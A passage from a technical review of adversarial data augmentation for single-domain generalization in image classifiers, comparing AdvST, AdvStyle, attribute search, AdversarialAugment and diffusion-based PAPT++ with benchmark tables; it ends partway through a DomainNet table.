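The theory behind the objective defines a worst case over distributions in which each transformation has one setting shared by all pictures, but the algorithm chooses a separate setting for each picture. Separate settings can reach a higher loss, because a shared brightness change cannot darken some pictures and brighten others. The two problems are therefore not equal in general, contrary to the paper's claim.

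### One step of the search

Take a brightness setting $\omega$ that adds the same amount to every pixel, and write $d$ for the squared feature distance. One ascent step with step size $\eta$ is

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega+\eta\sum_p\frac{\partial}{\partial x_p}\{\ell-\gamma d\},$$

with the slopes taken at the current altered picture. The sum over pixels is what separates this search from ADA's.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, and the loss has slopes of 0.9, −0.8, 0.7 and −0.6 with respect to them. With $\eta=0.2$, a pixel search changes the pixels by 0.18, −0.16, 0.14 and −0.12, which is a fine light-and-dark pattern. The brightness search adds the slopes to get 0.2, and brightens every pixel by 0.04. Adding the slopes mostly cancels the noise-like patterns that dominate a pixel search.

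As in ADA, the penalty has no slope at an unaltered picture, so it first acts at the second step. If a single feature rises by 0.1 per unit of brightness, then $d=0.01\omega^2$, and the penalty's slope is 0.08 at $\omega=0.04$ and $\gamma=100$. If the loss still has a slope of 0.2, the next step adds only 0.024. The setting converges to 0.1, where the two slopes are equal. AdvST's digit experiments use these values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$ and allow up to 20 steps per picture.

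For a hue setting, each pixel's slope in the sum is multiplied by the rate at which that pixel changes with hue. Changing the hue doesn't alter grey pixels, so on a plain MNIST digit the gradient for this setting is zero until another setting has added colour.

### What the list adds on digits

In an ablation of AdvST-ME on digits, a version without the transformations averaged 59.3% accuracy on the four targets. Adding the transformations raised this to 77.0%, and two extra training terms brought it to 80.0%. One of these terms pulls the features of same-class pictures together, and the other discourages overconfident predictions. The transformations account for most of the gain, but the ablation doesn't separate the effect of searching for high loss from that of the added variety.

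The two kinds of search differ most clearly on USPS. ADA did worse than ERM there in Volpi and colleagues' experiments, whereas AdvST reaches 94.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for ERM. Zheng and colleagues removed one augmentation at a time and found that scaling mattered most for USPS, whose digits are larger than MNIST's. AdvST also stayed accurate on the source dataset, MNIST, at 99.0% compared with 98.8% for ERM.

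Changing $\gamma$ lowered average digit accuracy by at most 1.94 points. The list of augmentations seems to limit the search more than the feature penalty does, so choosing the list is the more important decision. Removing any one augmentation lowered the average, but the effect differed by target. Removing translation, for example, sharply lowered accuracy on SYN but raised it on MNIST-M, which someone with only MNIST could not have known in advance.

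### Searching over colour statistics

Labels are harder to keep valid when a network labels every pixel of a street scene. Moving a car ten pixels to the left would make the old label map wrong along the car's edges. Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* with AdvStyle, a search that leaves every object where it is.

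AdvStyle computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each colour channel, which gives six numbers per picture. It subtracts the mean from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation to get a normalised picture $\bar x$. It then takes one gradient step on the six numbers to raise the loss and rebuilds the picture as

$$x^{+}=\bar x\,\sigma^{+}+\mu^{+}.$$

The step on a channel's mean is the brightness step above, applied to red, green or blue alone. The step on its standard deviation changes that channel's contrast. As long as $\sigma^{+}$ stays positive, a pixel that was brighter than its neighbour in some channel remains brighter, so edges stay in place and no object can appear or disappear.

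AdvStyle has no distance penalty, so only the step size limits how much the image changes. This is mostly enough to preserve the class, but a standard deviation near zero in all three channels would make the image blank. Zhong and colleagues found that step sizes between 1 and 10 worked best, and suggest that a step size of 40 hurts training because the colours become unrealistic.

The four networks below were trained on scenes from a computer game and tested on three sets of real street photographs. Training for all four also included ordinary colour changes and blur. Scores are mean intersection over union.

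| Added search | Average over the three real sets |
|---|---|
| None | 27.42 |
| Pixels, as in ADA | 33.97 |
| Colour statistics | 37.39 |
| Either, chosen at random | 38.20 |

Searching over six numbers worked better than searching over every pixel, but adding the pixel search still helped a little, so the two searches don't find entirely the same weaknesses. Giving each quarter of the picture its own six numbers raised the score only to 37.76.

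AdvStyle makes the game pictures only slightly more like the real ones. Zhong and colleagues compared pixel histograms and found that it reduced the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the game and the real sets from 0.417 to 0.395, or about 5%. The network may benefit mainly from learning to ignore colour rather than from seeing the right colours.

The same kind of change works less well inside the network, where layers have far more than three channels, so the search has far more than six numbers to set. Applied to the outputs of the first and second layers of a ResNet-50, it gave smaller gains (scores of 34.76 and 31.15). It made no difference at the third layer and lowered the score to 26.92 at the fourth. Zhong and colleagues explain that the statistics of deeper layers capture more content and less style, which is consistent with the trouble Qiao and Peng had with noise in deep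 layers.

Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, place AdvStyle among methods that transfer style without a target image to copy. They also describe a recent shift in street-scene research towards adapting large pretrained models, where the goal is to preserve broad knowledge rather than create it through augmentation.

### Searching over named attributes

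In *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (2020), Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues assume that an engineer knows which attributes will vary at test time but not by how much. They built three versions of their method, each of which alters images differently.

- For rendered objects, an image generator takes a code of 13 bits for shape, size, material and position. The class is the object's colour, which is not in the code.
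- For MNIST, a 2 × 3 matrix of six numbers rotates, shifts, scales or skews the digit.
- For CIFAR-10 photographs, two numbers set the strength of noise and blur.

They introduce the method as a search for the highest loss within a limited range of attributes, but their algorithm instead looks for settings that keep the classification loss low while moving the picture's features and attributes far from the original. This reverses both of ADA's terms. The classifier's prediction now serves as a check that the label still fits, but the search also steers away from pictures the classifier gets wrong.

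A pixel search can hardly shift a digit, and the MNIST results reflect this. On digits shifted by up to 10 pixels, ERM scored 27.67%, ADA 29.09% and the attribute search 52.95%. On digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, the attribute search scored 84.93%, barely above ERM's 84.44% and below M-ADA's 87.37%. The test set contained the same kinds of change as the search, so these results show how the attribute search performs when the engineer has chosen the right kinds of change to search over.

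The searches differ in size and in what they rule out.

| Search | Numbers per picture | Changes ruled out by design |
|---|---|---|
| ADA on digits | 3,072 | None |
| AdvST | At most 7 | Redrawing strokes, new backgrounds, new textures |
| AdvStyle | 6 | Moving edges, adding objects, changing shapes |
| Attributes, MNIST | 6 | Recolouring, bending single strokes |
| Attributes, photographs | 2 | Everything except noise and blur |
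| Attributes, rendered objects | 13 | Recolouring, if the generator obeys its code |

### The price of a short list

Large changes are safe only along the listed directions, and the list may not include the shift the model will face. AdvStyle can't produce rain or snow, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, because it changes only six colour statistics. None of AdvST's 12 augmentations turns a photo of an elephant into a line drawing. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* calls this problem a "lottery dilemma", in which a model does well on targets that happen to resemble its augmented data and badly on others.

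Training on a short list of changes can still help with changes outside the list. Gokhale and colleagues report the following accuracies on photographs corrupted at the highest severity.

| Corruption | ERM | Search over noise and blur |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 67.7 |
| Frost | 63.3 | 79.2 |
| Contrast | 71.2 | 81.5 |
| Fog | 73.1 | 79.0 |
| Brightness | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| JPEG compression | 71.3 | 69.5 |
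| Pixelation | 54.9 | 48.6 |

The search never produced frost, fog or low contrast, yet accuracy rose on all three. Accuracy fell on brightness, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion, contrary to the claim in the paper's appendix of improvements in all 15 categories. The falls are small except for pixelation, and the paper does not report how much the results varied across repeated runs. The table shows no obvious rule for predicting which unlisted shifts a list will help with.

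A small search space may also contain few hard examples. *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) notes that attacks on attributes lower accuracy much less than attacks on pixels, especially when only a few attributes can vary. The paper therefore searches over both at once, which brings back the pixel changes that the list was meant to exclude.

### Transformations that change the class

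Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, but tilting it by 20 degrees does not, so whether a transformation preserves the class depends on how large it is. AdvST includes rotation in its MNIST experiments and keeps the original labels, and Zheng and colleagues state no limit on the angle. The attribute search on MNIST uses a matrix that can express a half-turn or a mirror image, and the algorithm listing sets no bound on the matrix either. The test images are rotated by at most 45 degrees, but that limit does not apply to the training images.

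A worst-case search makes such accidents more likely than their share of the range would suggest. Suppose a well-trained network gives an upside-down 6 a probability of 0.001 of being a 6. The loss under the old label is then 6.9, ten times the loss on an image where the network gives the correct digit and one other a probability of 0.5 each. If the search gets close enough to a half-turn, it moves towards it because the network correctly classifies the result as a 9. AdvST's feature penalty discourages this, since a 6 and a 9 should have different features. Gradient steps may also never get that far, and nobody has reported how often they do.

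Recolouring doesn't change a digit's class, but it makes the label wrong where colour defines the class. Among the rendered objects of Gokhale and colleagues, AdvST's hue setting would turn a red cube blue and keep the label "red". A hue change is likewise safe for a network that finds traffic lights, but not for one that must tell whether they are red.

Gokhale and colleagues left colour off their list for this reason. But when they gave too much weight to exploring new attributes, the generator still produced pictures with several objects in different colours, for which no single label was right. It did this even though it had trained only on pictures of one object and its code had no bit for colour or for the number of objects. A list of attributes therefore restricts the picture only to the extent that the generator keeps everything else fixed. A formula such as AdvStyle's doesn't have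 this weakness.

Other transformations can destroy the class without producing a different one. Translation can push a digit out of the frame, scaling can shrink it to a dot, and reducing the contrast to zero leaves a uniform grey image. Ranges that are safe for each transformation alone aren't necessarily safe together. A digit that is readable at half its size, or with a quarter of it hidden, may be unreadable when both changes are applied.

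### The same pictures with a different learning rate

In *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a search like AdvST's, including its feature penalty, but change how the network learns from the results. Their optimiser, LEAwareSGD, adjusts the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights.

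The adjustment depends on the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which a tiny disturbance grows or shrinks over time. Here the disturbance is a small shift $\delta$ in the weights. One training step turns $\delta$ into approximately $(I-\alpha H)\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of the factor by which each step changes the size of $\delta$, so it is negative when disturbances die out and positive when they grow. Zhang and colleagues aim for a value just below zero, which they call the "edge of chaos", because they believe features found there generalise better.

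Whenever the exponent rises by some amount $\Delta$, they set

$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha\,e^{-0.1\,\Delta},$$

and otherwise leave the learning rate unchanged. They also add weight decay, which tends to keep the exponent negative.

For a network with one weight, a second derivative of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a disturbance by 0.8, so the exponent is $\log 0.8\approx-0.22$. Even if the exponent rose steadily to zero, the rule would lower the learning rate by only about 2%. The rule lowers the learning rate whenever the exponent rises but doesn't restore it when the exponent falls, so larger cuts require the exponent to rise and fall repeatedly. In that case the rule works much like an ordinary schedule of shrinking learning rates, and the right control would be a fixed schedule with the same total decrease.

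Zhang and colleagues report higher averages than AdvST on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. Whatever the cause, the optimiser does nothing about invalid labels, so an upside-down 6, which looks like a 9, is still labelled as a 6 in training.

### Can a method learn which transformations are safe?

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* uses a fixed pool of transformations, such as blur, colour changes and histogram equalisation, and assumes that they all preserve the label. It groups them by type of shift and applies each group to the whole source set, which creates several surrogate domains. A *bi-level* method solves one optimisation problem inside another, and could in principle use the outer problem to choose the transformations, but this method does not.

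The inner problem trains the classifier on the original pictures. The outer problem trains a second network, a *domain prompt encoder*, on the surrogate domains. This encoder uses a batch of pictures to compute numbers that rescale and offset the classifier's features to suit that batch. The method learns how to adapt to a kind of shift, but a person still decides which shifts are safe.

Learning which transformations preserve the class is difficult with a single source, because a high loss can come from either a valid picture that the network misreads or an invalid one that it reads correctly, and the copied label doesn't distinguish them. If an outer problem kept the transformations with the lowest loss, it would discard useful hard cases along with the mislabelled ones. If it kept those with the highest loss, it would favour half-turns. Telling the two cases apart requires information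 from outside the training loop, such as human judgements of altered pictures or a separate model that already recognises the classes. Zheng and colleagues suggest choosing augmentations using partial knowledge about the target, such as a description of its style. This could make the list of augmentations more relevant, but it would not show how far a 6 can be rotated before its label becomes wrong.

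## Can a generative model make larger changes that keep the class?

An image generator can produce a line drawing of an elephant, which no chain of rotations and colour changes can make from a photo. The classifier's loss gradient can pass through the pixels to the generator's weights or inputs, so a search for worst-case images can adjust those instead of the pixels, and every result is an image the generator can produce. Whether that image still shows the right class depends on how far the search is allowed to move the generator from its normal behaviour.

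### Changing the weights of an image-to-image network

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, start from networks that take in a picture and return a picture, such as one trained to compress and rebuild photographs. Small changes to the weights of such a network make it return a distorted version of its input. Their method, AdversarialAugment, looks for the weight changes that most raise the classifier's loss:

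$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell(\theta;c_{\phi+\delta}(x),y)\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\nu\,\lVert\phi_i\rVert_2\ \text{ for every layer } i.$$

Here $c$ is the image-to-image network, $\phi_i$ the trained weights of its layer $i$, and $\delta_i$ the change to them. The chosen limit of $\nu=0.015$ keeps the change to each layer's weights within 1.5% of their norm. A limit of 1 would let the search set every weight to zero and return a blank picture.

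Searching over weights favours different changes from searching over pixels. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so the slope for one filter weight sums contributions from the whole picture. Noise-like patterns tend to cancel in this sum, as they do for the brightness setting in AdvST. The results fit this explanation. With a super-resolution network as the generator, the average error on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 32.0% to 14.9%, whereas M-ADA's pixel search without the reconstruction reward had not helped with blur.

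Two limits protect the class, $\nu$ and the *structural similarity index*. The index compares brightness, contrast and local structure in two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. When an altered picture scores too low against its original, a line search looks for a milder version. ADA has no such check on individual pictures. Because the index measures resemblance to the original, a faithful sketch of the same elephant would fail the check. Requiring this resemblance is reasonable for corruptions, which leave the composition intact, but it rules out most changes of domain.

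Calian and colleagues also prove, for an idealised two-class version, that the error under future corruptions goes to zero as the training set grows. The proof assumes that the searched corruptions cover all future ones and that none of them changes the true label, so it assumes there is no conflict between covering enough corruptions and keeping labels valid.

They tested the coverage assumption by adjusting the weights of two networks to imitate the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The average similarity to the real corruptions was 0.91 for the super-resolution network and 0.84 for the compression network, with poor results on snow and brightness. Because this test used a mild penalty on weight changes instead of the 1.5% limit, the actual search may not reach everything the networks can produce.

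Which network does the drawing matters a great deal, as the following percentages show.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.4 | 91.2 |
| Search through a super-resolution network | 15.5 | 93.4 |
| Search through an image-completion network | 23.1 | 92.6 |
| Search through a compression network | 29.2 | 75.2 |
| AugMix | 12.3 | 96.1 |
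| DeepAugment | 11.9 | 92.6 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0 | 95.4 |
| Both, plus search through super-resolution | 7.8 | 94.9 |

The compression network lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. Calian and colleagues suspect that it severely blurs such small images even when its weights barely change.

AugMix combines randomly chosen standard image alterations, and DeepAugment passes images through image-to-image networks with randomly distorted weights. Neither searches for images with high loss, yet both outperform AdversarialAugment when each method is used alone. Adding AdversarialAugment's search to both lowers the error by only 0.16 points.

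The search helps more on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Adding it to AugMix and DeepAugment, with four image-to-image networks used together, lowered a relative error score from 70.1 to 62.9. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, rose from 22.3% to 27.8%. Because the search requires several backward passes through the image-to-image network, Calian and colleagues shrank the ImageNet pictures to 128 × 128 pixels to keep the computation manageable.

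### Drawing new pictures from a prompt

A text-to-image generator doesn't need a source picture. PAPT++, whose risk bound appeared earlier, uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a *diffusion model*. Such a model is trained to predict the noise added to a picture. To generate a picture in PAPT++, it starts from pure noise and removes a little in each of 50 steps, guided by a text prompt.

Xu and colleagues keep the generator's 1.07 billion parameters fixed and train a small *LoRA adapter* (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. PAPT++ uses rank 4, so a 320 × 320 matrix with 102,400 weights needs only 2,560 adapter weights.

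1. Train an adapter for 80 steps so that pictures for the prompt "a photo of a [class]" match the prompt and differ from one another. A network trained on human preferences scores the match, and the features of another pretrained network measure how alike the pictures are.
2. Draw 32 *reference images* per class and keep them fixed.
3. Train the classifier on the source domain.
4. Freeze the classifier and update a new adapter for 10 steps, to raise the classifier's loss on generated pictures while still denoising the references well.
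5. Draw 16 pictures per class, label each with the class in its prompt, and train the classifier on them together with the source data for 20 epochs.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been eight rounds, each continuing from the previous adapter.

For the seven classes of PACS, this gives 224 references and 112 training pictures per round, or 896 over all rounds. The paper is inconsistent about whether pictures from earlier rounds stay in the training set. Its formula uses only those from the current round, but according to its discussion of the ablations, the method keeps the earlier ones too.

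The source pictures affect the generated ones only through the classifier. The paper's conclusion describes the references as built from source data, but the objective that produces them doesn't include any source pictures. The uncertainty set therefore surrounds the generator's images of a dog, for example, whereas ADA's surrounds the source domain. This allows large changes, so a network trained on sketches can receive a full-colour photograph in the first round.

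The classifier's gradient reaches only the last few of the 50 denoising steps. Xu and colleagues first pass it back through the final step alone, then add one earlier step after every 16 updates, so an 80-update run ends with gradients through five steps. Late steps mostly determine fine detail, so the search may influence texture more than layout, although the adapter itself acts at every step.

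PAPT, the predecessor that Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, changes the generator's inputs instead of its weights. It learns a vector for each class from source pictures and uses it in the prompt in place of the class name. It then learns style vectors, pushing each one away from the styles already stored, while a separate term is meant to keep the class recognisable. PAPT doesn't use the classifier while learning these styles, so it searches for new styles rather than styles that cause high loss.

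PAPT++ uses 11.7 GB of graphics memory on average and 17.7 GB at peak when it processes one picture at a time, compared with 8.0 and 10.5 GB for PAPT. Xu and colleagues do not report training time, but the classifier trains for 160 epochs after the initial stage, in eight rounds of 20. The generator is not used at test time, so it adds no computation when the finished classifier runs.

### What the denoising term protects

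In each round, the adapter minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{den}}-0.002\,\mathcal L_{\text{risk}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{risk}}$ is the classifier's average loss on generated pictures. To compute $\mathcal L_{\text{den}}$, the method mixes noise into a reference image, asks the adapted generator to predict that noise, and takes the squared error. One extra unit of classification loss is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.002 to the denoising error.

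This keeps the generator able to restore the reference dogs. But the classifier trains on other pictures, which the generator makes from fresh noise and the method never compares with the references. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the denoising term "does not directly supervise each generated high-risk sample". A generated picture that looks more like a horse would still enter training as a dog, because its label comes from the prompt.

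The measurements on PACS show how picture quality changes. ImageReward is a learned score of how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better.

| Pictures | Loss of the guiding classifier | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| No search for high loss | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Full method | 0.79 | −0.58 |
| No denoising of references | 0.93 | −1.47 |

The denoising term helps, since removing it more than doubles the deficit in ImageReward. The search is meant to find pictures that the guiding classifier gets wrong. It lowers ImageReward by 1.36, yet surprisingly raises that classifier's average loss only from 0.78 to 0.79 (first column). The loss of the independent network mentioned earlier rose by 0.65. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty carries over to other classifiers, but they don't explain why the guiding classifier's own loss barely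 rose. The low weight on the loss may be one reason.

The paper checks the labels only with the CLIP test described earlier, which assigned 87.5% of the full method's pictures to the intended class. If that rate holds for all 896 PACS pictures, about 112 fail the test. Some of these failures may be CLIP's errors, because about one in ten of the reference images also fail, and those images are supposed to define the class. CLIP is also not independent of the generator, because Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder to process its prompts. A picture generated for a class can pass the CLIP test and still look wrong to a person, and the paper reports no human labels.

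### When the references are too alike

The average benefit of the denoising term hides large differences between sources. The following figures are accuracies on the remaining domains of each dataset.

| Source domain | Full method | No denoising of references |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, Art Painting | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| PACS, Cartoon | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| PACS, Photo | 61.1 | 59.0 |
| PACS, Sketch | 82.2 | 75.8 |
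| VLCS, VOC2007 | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| VLCS, Caltech101 | 71.4 | 60.6 |
| VLCS, SUN09 | 75.1 | 75.2 |

On VLCS, nearly all of the benefit comes from the Caltech101 source. On PACS, a network trained on paintings does better without the constraint. Chance could explain the result for paintings, because the ablation doesn't report variation between runs and the accuracy of PAPT++ on CIFAR-10-C varied by 1.9 to 3.1 points. Chance is less likely to explain the 10.8-point benefit with Caltech101 as the source.

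Tying the generator to references limits it to the variety they contain. A generator optimised only to match the prompt tends to repeat a few high-scoring compositions. For example, Xu and colleagues show images of glasses that all face the camera, with similar frames and blurred, colourful backgrounds. Removing the term that rewards variety among references lowers accuracy on PACS from 73.4% to 68.2%. Skipping reference learning gives 70.7%, so uniform references are worse than none on this dataset. On VLCS, they are slightly better than none (72.0% against 71.6%), and the full method reaches 74.2%.

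### How hard to push the generator

Xu and colleagues report that accuracy rises with the weight on classification loss up to a point and then falls. Their main experiments use a weight of 0.002, and their appendix also reports results for 0.5. With the same prompt guidance, the larger weight raises PACS accuracy by almost two points, to 75.3%, but lowers VLCS accuracy from 74.2% to 71.3%. The better weight therefore depends on the dataset, and choosing it without target data is as hard as choosing ADA's $\gamma$.

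Another control is *guidance*, a standard technique that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. At the higher loss weight, PACS accuracy was 73.2% with weak guidance, 75.3% with moderate and 73.3% with strong, and VLCS showed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues explain that strong guidance keeps pictures typical and therefore easy, while weak guidance lets the search degrade them into images with no clear content. A feature penalty involves much the same compromise, but it ties the image to a source picture instead of a prompt.

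The pictures also drift over the rounds. In a sample of generated dogs, the average ImageReward fell from −1.71 in round five to −2.28 in round eight. Xu and colleagues say that "many" of the displayed pictures keep recognisable dog-related cues, so some may not. Drift should be easier to limit here than in ADA, because every round uses the same references, while ADA resets its measure of distance each round. The falling scores suggest that fixed references slow the drift but don't stop it.

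### Are the target domains still unseen?

Stable Diffusion learned from a very large collection of captioned images, which almost certainly included sketches, cartoons and paintings of dogs and horses. In a test on PACS, the generator can therefore supply close substitutes for pictures from the target domains, even if the classifier is given no labelled pictures from them. Some of the accuracy gain may then come from the generator's training data rather than from the worst-case search.

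The PAPT ablation gives indirect evidence on this. Each row below uses a different PACS domain for training, and the figures are accuracies on the other three domains.

| Source domain | Source data only | Plain "a photo of a [class]" | Learned classes, named styles | Full PAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 34.0 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 62.1 |
| Art Painting | 58.6 | 59.2 | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| Cartoon | 66.4 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
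| Sketch | 27.5 | 66.9 | 69.4 | 80.3 |
| Average | 46.6 | 58.8 | 66.3 | 72.7 |

The plain prompt uses no search or learned vectors, yet it accounts for 12.2 of the 26.1 points gained on average. Most of that comes from the sketch source, where accuracy rises by 39 points. Photographs are one of the three target domains for a network trained on sketches, and the prompt explicitly names photographs. PAPT++ uses the same wording, so its prompt names a target domain in three of its four PACS experiments.

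Named styles raise the same concern. PAPT starts from three hand-picked styles: watercolour, oil painting and pixelated pictures. The first two are kinds of painting, and Art Painting is a PACS domain. Xu and colleagues tried two other starting lists and concluded that the choice hardly matters, because PACS accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. But one of those lists contains ink drawing and the other contains line art, both close to the Sketch domain. A more informative test would start from styles unlike any of the targets.

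Xu and colleagues list the scores of PAPT++ beside those of UDIM, a 2024 method that changes how the classifier is trained and uses no image generator. This comparison suggests the same conclusion.

| PACS source | UDIM, ResNet-18 | PAPT++, ResNet-18 | UDIM, ResNet-50 | PAPT++, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art Painting | 80.5 | 70.0 | 82.4 | 79.2 |
| Cartoon | 80.3 | 80.5 | 84.2 | 82.1 |
| Photo | 60.9 | 61.1 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
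| Sketch | 65.6 | 82.2 | 64.0 | 81.7 |

With the smaller network, PAPT++ leads on average only because of its results when trained on sketches, where the training data most obviously lacks photographs. When trained on paintings, it does much worse than UDIM. With the larger network, it also gains 5.7 points when trained on photos. The photo prompt names no target, so this part of the gain is harder to attribute to requested target data, although the generator can still use what it learned from paintings and cartoons.

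Imported data can help without bringing in a new style. VLCS contains only photographs, and the plain prompt still accounts for 6.3 of the 11.4 points that PAPT gains on it. On CIFAR-10-C, PAPT++ beats ERM by 14.5 points under the mildest corruptions and by 9.6 under the most severe. If PAPT++ mainly made the network more robust to corruption, we would expect its lead to grow with severity. The larger lead on nearly clean images also looks more like the ordinary benefit of extra training data.

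Some evidence from TerraIncognita points the other way. This dataset contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at fixed locations, and a web collection is unlikely to hold many pictures in the style of one camera. When Xu and colleagues trained on three locations and tested on the fourth, PAPT++ averaged 55.2% across the four test locations and ERM averaged 46.1%. PAPT++ did better than ERM at three locations but worse at the other, where it scored 52.7% and ERM scored 56.9%. Extra pictures of the same animals could still explain part of the gain, and training on three source domains makes this task easier than single-domain generalization.

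How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. If an engineer needs a classifier for cartoons, it isn't a problem that the generator has already learned from cartoons. The generator will probably help less with a new medical scanner, because the web has few of its pictures. The objection is more serious when PAPT++ is compared with ADA, which uses no pictures from a generator. Both kinds of method usually start from a pretrained classifier, but PAPT++ adds the knowledge in a generator and several scoring networks.

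Retraining the generator without sketches, cartoons and paintings would test the objection directly, but it would take a lot of compute. A control that needs less compute would be to give ADA and UDIM the same plain-prompt pictures and compare all the methods again. Neither PAPT paper reports either experiment.

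## How much does accuracy improve on the standard benchmarks?

Papers on single-domain generalization use different networks, training schedules and ordinary augmentation, all of which also affect ERM's accuracy. A method's percentage-point gain over ERM in the same paper is therefore a better measure than its accuracy, although a poorly trained ERM network inflates the gain.

### Digits

Every network trains on 10,000 MNIST images, and ERM averages 49.3% on the four targets. The gains below, in percentage points, come from Qiao and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*. Of the methods not yet described, d-SNE pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen standard augmentations.

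| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-SNE | −1.6 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +16.2 | +2.8 |
| ADA | +7.7 | +7.7 | +5.7 | +0.3 | +5.3 |
| M-ADA | +14.7 | +15.2 | +9.3 | +1.6 | +10.2 |
| RandAugment | +27.0 | +21.3 | +19.9 | +0.4 | +17.1 |
| AdvST | +39.7 | +27.1 | +38.4 | +17.9 | +30.8 |
| Bi-level method | +42.3 | +32.5 | +40.1 | +19.1 | +33.4 |

The average for d-SNE is misleading because the gain comes entirely from USPS, the target most like MNIST, and d-SNE does worse than ERM on the three distant targets. ADA and M-ADA make almost all of their gain on the distant targets.

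ADA's 5.3-point gain is at the high end. ADA gained 2.6 points over ERM in Zhao and colleagues' ten-run comparison, and Volpi and colleagues' results after four rounds, averaged over $\gamma$, also show a 2.6-point gain.

The ERM, ADA and M-ADA scores agree to the first decimal in all three papers, so the two later papers probably copied them, which can distort gains. For example, Zheng and colleagues list ME-ADA at 59.3%, the score of its Bayesian version, next to ERM at 49.3%. The real gain was 6.4 points rather than 10, because the ERM network of Zhao and colleagues scored 52.9%.

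### PACS

Zhang and colleagues compare pixel searches with AdvST and with their own optimiser, LEAwareSGD, combined with an AdvST-style search. Xu and colleagues don't include ADA, M-ADA or AdvST in their single-source comparisons, so the two sets of results share few methods besides ERM. Each accuracy below is averaged over the four possible source domains.

| Paper and network | Method | Accuracy | Gain over ERM |
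|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | ERM | 57.80 | |
| | ADA | 61.11 | +3.31 |
| | ME-ADA | 60.22 | +2.42 |
| | AdvST | 67.06 | +9.26 |
| | LEAwareSGD | 69.46 | +11.66 |
| Xu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | ERM | 49.34 | |
| | UDIM | 71.83 | +22.49 |
| | PAPT++ | 73.43 | +24.09 |
| Xu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | ERM | 66.90 | |
| | UDIM | 74.90 | +8.00 |
| | PAPT++ | 79.37 | +12.47 |

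The gain of PAPT++ over ERM halves when the network changes from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, mostly because ERM improves by 17.6 points. A larger network usually helps much less on this task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same change adds 1.2 points to AdvST and 1.9 to LEAwareSGD. The ResNet-18 ERM score of 49.34% therefore probably reflects a weak training recipe as well as a smaller network. PAPT++ would gain 15.6 points instead of 24.1 if it were compared with the other ResNet-18 baseline, 57.80%.

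Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 9.47 points on PACS in their abstract. That figure is their method's lead over AdvST when both train on a tenth of the source images. When both train on all the images, the lead is 2.40 points.

LEAwareSGD's four source-domain scores average 69.79%, which exceeds the reported average of 69.46% by exactly the reported standard deviation of 0.33. The gap also equals the standard deviation on OfficeHome and DomainNet. The per-domain scores may be means plus one standard deviation, so the reported averages are the safer figures.

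### OfficeHome

OfficeHome has 65 classes instead of seven, and the pixel searches gain less on it.

| Paper and network | Method | Accuracy | Gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | ERM | 43.60 | |
| | ADA | 44.75 | +1.15 |
| | ME-ADA | 45.35 | +1.75 |
| | AdvST | 52.60 | +9.00 |
| | LEAwareSGD | 54.38 | +10.78 |
| Xu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | ERM | 54.50 | |
| | UDIM | 58.30 | +3.80 |
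| | PAPT | 62.03 | +7.53 |
| | PAPT++ | 65.36 | +10.86 |

ADA's small average gain hides a loss. When the source is clipart, ADA scores 36.07% and ERM 39.31%.

The ResNet-50 baseline is doubtful. Xu and colleagues report the same four source-domain scores, to two decimals, for ERM and for CORAL, a method that aligns feature statistics across domains. Two separate training procedures are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error, and the gain of 10.86 points may be off by an unknown amount.

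### DomainNet

On DomainNet, the networks train on real photographs, and the 345 classes make the task much harder. Zhang and colleagues list these accuracies for a ResNet-18.

| Method | Painting | Infograph | Clipart | Sketch | Quickdraw | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 38.05 | 13.31 | 37.89 | 26.26 | 3.36 | 23.77 | |
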